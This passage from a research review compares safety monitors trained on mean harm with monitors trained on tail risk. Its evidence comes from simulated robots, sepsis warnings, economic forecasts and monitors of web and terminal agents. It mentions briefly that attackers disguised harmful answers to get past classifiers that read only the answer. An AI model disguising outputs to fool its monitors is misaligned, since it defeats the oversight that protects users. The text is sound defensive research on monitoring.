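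Anthropic's classifiers benefited from a similar addition, reading the prompt along with the answer. The previous generation read only the answer, so attackers could disguise it to look innocent. Attackers had less than half as many high-risk successes per attempt against a classifier that read both, although that rate is based on only two successes. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, at least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled malicious were safe, so a guard that reads only the prompt groups each harmful exchange with many harmless ones. When their classifiers read only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe.

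## Do tail targets do better in experiments?

No published experiment appears to have trained one language-model monitor to predict mean harm and another to predict a tail on the same runs, then compared their misses at the same false-alarm rate. Park and colleagues came close with their quantile predictor for math solutions, but they did not train the same network to predict the mean. The existing comparisons come from simulated robots, hospital patients and forecasts of economic growth.

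Most of the robot experiments compare policies, the rules agents use to choose their actions. A policy trained on a tail target can change how often harm occurs, whereas a monitor only ranks runs that another system produces. If there is no safe way to do a task, no training target can make the policy safe, but a monitor could still flag the dangerous runs.

### A safe average with an unsafe tail

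Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst runs become when training limits only the average cost. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot moves among hazards, and every violation adds to the run's cost. Each run lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost limit of 25. The researchers ran each trained policy 100 times and called it tail-safe if its ten worst runs also averaged a cost of at most 25, which is a limit on CVaR for the worst 10%.

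The experiments covered five standard algorithms designed to keep the mean cost within the budget. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task was tail-safe. In each combination, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

One algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), had a mean cost of 19, which was within the budget, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of its total cost.

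CPO was also the only one of the nine that met the mean budget, but its average reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms on the same task. The other eight policies were unsafe on average as well as in the tail, so an operator who looked only at mean cost would have rejected them.

### Tail-aware training among dense hazards

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of training:

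- A network predicted the worst violation still to come, and the policy pursued reward freely only where the network predicted none.
- The policy received the remaining budget as an input and a penalty in place of its reward once the budget ran out.
- The penalty on cost rose when the last ten training runs had too heavy a tail. The worst 10% of ten runs is a single run, so this signal was noisy.
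- A network predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the policy paid a penalty based on the highest ones.

On the navigation task PointGoal1, no policy from these families became tail-safe. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On another navigation task, the last two methods again had rewards near zero, and the average cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

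Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task. If so, a penalty that steers the robot away from danger also steers it away from its goal. In the navigation tasks, runs that were both safe and productive were absent or rare. On one task, they made up at most 7% of runs with the researchers' own method.

They also varied the number of hazards, with only one training run for each setting. With one hazard, 90% of runs stayed within the budget and the worst tenth averaged 41. With two hazards, 94% stayed within the budget, but the worst tenth averaged 116. A yes/no label for exceeding the budget would therefore rank the second policy as safer, while a graded measure of harm would reflect that its worst runs were nearly three times as harmful.

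### Changing the target or tightening the budget

Results were better on locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot runs and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. The researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, predicts 16 quantiles of future cost and penalizes the average of the four highest. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other.

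The tail target does not explain this success. Tetteh and Fleming retrained OQ-SAC using the average of all 16 quantiles, so that the penalty depended on mean cost. The policies were still tail-safe. They also gave SAC-Lagrangian, one of the standard algorithms, a mean budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25.

| Training | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: worst-tenth cost | Hopper: reward | Hopper: worst-tenth cost |
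|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC, tail penalty | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, mean penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, mean budget 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, stricter mean budget | 1,693 | at most 25 | 1,000 | at most 25 |

The first three rows show averages over three training runs, and the last row shows one run per task. On HalfCheetah, the tail version of OQ-SAC had half as much training as the mean version, so their rewards are not directly comparable. On Hopper, both versions had the same amount of training and the mean version earned more reward, but the results varied too much between runs to show that it is better.

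A stricter mean budget did not always make an algorithm tail-safe. PPO-Lagrangian, another standard algorithm, became tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5 but failed on HalfCheetah with every budget the researchers tried. On HalfCheetah, the stricter budget also left SAC-Lagrangian with a much lower reward than OQ-SAC. The tail target can't be the reason for that gap, because OQ-SAC did not lose reward in this way when it used a mean penalty.

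Tightening the budget for mean cost can work partly because the mean limits how large CVaR can be. If the mean cost is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of runs average at most 25. Budgets of 5 and 10 guarantee only 50 and 100, but the trained policies did better than that. A running robot can stay below the speed limit in every run, which brings both the mean and the tail to zero.

A tail target can do worse than a mean target if the tail is badly estimated. The experiments also included WCSAC, which assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution and estimates CVaR as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the worst 10%, the multiple is about 1.75. WCSAC was tail-safe on two locomotion tasks, but its reward on one of them was negative. On Hopper, its worst tenth averaged 180. On prefix B, the same assumption gives a CVaR of about 28 for the worst 1%, when the correct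 value is 100.

Lowering a monitor's threshold on mean harm is like setting a stricter budget, except that the drawback is extra alarms for minor harms instead of lost reward. The locomotion tasks don't measure this drawback because speeding is the only harm in them, so no separate minor harm can trigger extra alarms. They do show that a developer should compare a tail target with a lower mean threshold as well as with the original one.

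### Two summaries of one learned distribution

Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, compared different summaries of predicted harm while keeping the learning method the same. They trained simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough ground. A separate network predicted 32 quantiles of future safety cost, which covered tilting, folded legs and unwanted contact. The robots then practiced more often in conditions with a high predicted safety cost. One version scored conditions by the average of the two highest quantiles, and another by the average of all 32.

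Robots trained with the tail score completed 93.05% of test runs without a fall or other body contact, compared with 90.40% for the mean score. Both figures are averages over six test conditions and six training runs per score. The tail score did better in five of the six pairs of training runs, and its average lead across all six was 2.66 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −0.4 to 5.8 points. The researchers rightly decline to attribute the improvement to the tail score alone.

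Results at other settings weakly support the same conclusion. Success declined as the score moved from the 5% tail towards the mean, to 91.80% with a worst share of 10% and 91.28% with 20%. With a worst share of 1%, it was 92.25%. The definition of harm also mattered. Removing unwanted contacts from the cost raised the mean version's success to 91.17%, which closed nearly a third of the gap to the tail version.

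A tail computed directly from recent runs did worse than the learned tail, at 91.38%, and varied more. The researchers kept at most 128 recent runs for each condition, so the worst 5% contained at most seven. The learned tail could also use information from similar situations in other conditions.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested how well the tail score predicted events in the next two seconds. Body collisions followed the highest-scoring 10% of moments at 6.9 times the overall rate, and leg contacts at 2.8 times. The researchers did not report these figures for the mean score, although the same network supplies both scores, so the experiment does not show which is better for deciding when to raise an alarm. It shows only that a tail score may be better for choosing what a robot should practice.

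### A warning system for intensive care

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) compares two methods for giving early warning of "dead-ends" in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A dead-end is a condition from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. The earlier method predicted the expected outcome of each possible treatment, while the new method learned a distribution of outcomes and used its CVaR. The paper reports that the new method gave warnings ten hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

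These numbers alone don't show that a tail target ranks patients better. The outcome was death or survival, and with yes/no harm an exact CVaR never reverses the mean's ordering of two patients. It is also never below the mean, so at the same threshold its alarm comes no later than the mean's.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.15 and CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes. The CVaR of a patient with a 1.5% risk of death is 0.015/0.10 = 0.15, so the alarm goes off. A monitor that predicts the mean would raise an alarm only once the risk reached 15%, but lowering its threshold to 1.5% would produce the same alarms. Earlier warnings are therefore evidence for the tail target only if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate.

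The two methods also differed in that Killian and colleagues added a penalty that makes predictions more pessimistic for treatments that are rare in the data. Any improvement in ranking could come from this penalty, or from the network learning better when it has to predict a whole distribution.

### Changing which moments count

Several experiments improved early warnings by changing the event or the moment that the score describes. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a monitor for a robot arm that picks up objects. "TAIL" stands for "Task-Agnostic Imitation Learning", and the monitor did not use a tail target. They compared two scores. The first rates the present moment by whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed. The second covers the whole remaining run by predicting the worst momentary score still to come.

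This score uses the maximum-harm idea from distributional learning but averages over completions. Ahmed and Begum fitted it mainly with squared error, which makes its target the expected worst moment. The arm's policy was also deterministic, so a given situation had few possible completions, and their mean and tail would have been close.

Both scores had an overall AUC of 0.999 for separating safe from unsafe moments, but they differed in "deceptive" moments, when the momentary score looks good but the run later fails. An early warning is most useful in these cases. The average scores of good and bad cases there were 0.93 standard deviations apart for the whole-run score and 0.29 apart for the momentary one. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these gaps would correspond to AUCs of about 0.74 and 0.58.

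The result is only weak evidence about rare harm, because about 40% of the training runs failed. The amount of warning is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 in another.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labeling failed runs for a monitor of web-browsing agents, keeping everything else the same. The first labeled every prefix of a failed run "failure". The second used that label only from the first serious mistake that the agent never corrected. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have stopped about 90% of successful runs with the first method and 28% with the second.

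That is a large change, but it was measured at a fixed threshold. The new labels mark fewer prefixes as failures, which lowers the scores overall, and raising the old monitor's threshold would also have reduced its false alarms. Pan and colleagues therefore show that the label matters at a given threshold, but not how much it improves the ranking. In their tests of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting each version to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations.

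### Good rankings and late alarms

A monitor can rank prefixes well and still give poor warnings. In the first version of the PrefixGuard paper, Huang and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.900 on WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, and 0.557 on TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the monitor flagged only 28.7% of failed runs on WebArena, and 0.7% with more than three steps left. On TerminalBench, despite the lower AUPRC, it flagged 96.5% of failed runs, and 17.8% with more than three steps left.

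Part of the reason is that AUPRC depends on the base rate. The monitor had to recognize prefixes of failed runs with at most three steps left. These made up 36.3% of WebArena's prefixes and 7.0% of TerminalBench's, so random guessing would score 0.363 and 0.070. Huang and colleagues also derived the highest AUPRC that any monitor could reach when some failures leave no trace in the prefix. If r is the base rate and v the share of these failing prefixes with visible signs of trouble, the limit is

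v + r(1 − v)² / (1 − vr) + rv(1 − v)(1 − r) / (1 − vr)² × log(1/(vr)).

With v = 0.776, the limit is 0.90 on WebArena but about 0.82 on TerminalBench. The same visible evidence can therefore produce different scores on the two collections.

Another reason is that AUPRC and the false-alarm rate use different comparisons. Only 7.9% of the WebArena runs succeeded. If these runs were of average length, they supplied about one in eight of the prefixes that the monitor should score low, and the rest came from earlier parts of failed runs. A monitor could therefore get a high AUPRC mostly by telling the end of a failed run from its beginning. The alarm threshold depends instead on the highest score in each successful run.

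In a later version with additional WebArena runs, 22.4% of the runs succeeded. The AUPRC fell to 0.836, but the share of failed runs flagged before their last step rose to 51.4%. The researchers had also revised their method, so the added runs may not explain the whole change.

The later version also compares two events a monitor can predict, failure within three steps and failure at any time. Both targets are probabilities, and the thresholds were again set to target a 10% false-alarm rate. Lead time in the table is the share of the run remaining when the alarm is raised, averaged over all failed runs, with misses counted as 0.

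| Collection | Failures flagged, three-step target | Failures flagged, any-time target | Lead time, three-step target | Lead time, any-time target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51.4% | 65.7% | 3.5% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 87.8% | 16.5% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 74.1% | 69.6% | 5.9% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 87.9% | 22.4% | 62.3% |

The actual false-alarm rates were between 7% and 12%. Predicting failure at any time gave much earlier warning on all four collections but caught fewer failures on three of them. A developer could therefore gain this lead time while keeping an expected-value target. But these were ordinary task failures, and most runs failed in three of the collections, so the same change might help less with rare harm.

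Gao found that monitors that read a model's activations can also rank cases well but miss many of those they should flag. One had an AUC of 0.957 for recognizing high-stakes requests but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Another predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.935 and caught 72%. In an exploratory test, one change lowered the AUC but improved the results at the 10% threshold. A higher AUC or AUPRC therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that a tail-trained monitor gives better warnings.

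### The dispute over growth at risk

Economists have used much longer records to argue about tail forecasts. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) used quantile regression to forecast US economic growth from current growth and an index of financial conditions. When credit tightened, the low quantiles of future growth fell sharply while the high quantiles hardly moved. Central banks and other institutions now use such "growth-at-risk" forecasts to warn of possible recessions.

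In reply, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested many economic and financial predictors in *When Is Growth at Risk?* They found that the data supported useful forecasts of mean growth but of little else. Estimates of the spread and shape of the distribution of growth were imprecise, and no predictor gave reliable warning of tail risk beyond what it added to forecasts of the mean.

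The two findings are partly compatible. Adrian and colleagues found that the spread of possible growth widens as the mean falls. Suppose growth is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation a − bμ, where b is positive. Its 5% quantile is then

μ − 1.645(a − bμ) = (1 + 1.645b)μ − 1.645a.

This quantile falls faster than the mean, so the risk of a deep recession changes more than the average forecast suggests. But the quantile always ranks quarters in the same order as the mean, so a forecaster with a suitable threshold on the mean would raise the same alarms.

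The data are also scarce. Adrian and colleagues had about 170 quarters, of which the worst 5% are only eight or nine. AI developers can collect far more runs, but a monitor for rare catastrophes may have just as few examples of the outcomes that matter. The economic dispute also suggests a simple check. Before training on a tail target, developers can test whether prefixes with the same predicted mean differ in how bad their worst completions are. If the prefixes don't differ, a tail target won't improve the ranking.

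### The direct comparisons

Few of these experiments change only the target from a mean to a tail.

| Comparison | What the score or forecast was for | What changed | Result for the tail target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, OQ-SAC | Training a policy | Mean or tail penalty | No clear benefit on two tasks |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Choosing training conditions | Mean or tail score | Ahead in five of six pairs, but uncertain |
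| Killian and colleagues | Warning about patients | Mean or tail score, and a pessimism penalty | Earlier warnings, but yes/no harm |
| Growth at risk | Forecasting the economy | Forecasts of the mean or of the tail | Disputed |
| Ahmed and Begum | Monitoring a robot arm | Present moment or worst moment ahead | Not tested |
| Pan and colleagues | Monitoring web agents | Which prefixes count as failing | Not tested |
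| Huang and colleagues | Monitoring language-model agents | How far ahead to predict | Not tested |

A direct test for language-model agents would need graded harm scores, and it would need both runs with frequent minor harms and runs with rare severe ones. The average-outcome and tail-risk monitors should have the same inputs and training runs. The developer should set their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate and count only alarms that leave time to act.

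The number of catastrophes needed depends on how often the monitors disagree. Suppose 25% of the held-out catastrophes set off only the tail-trained monitor and 5% set off only the mean-trained one. A standard paired test would need about 57 catastrophes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 10% and 5%, it would need about 470.
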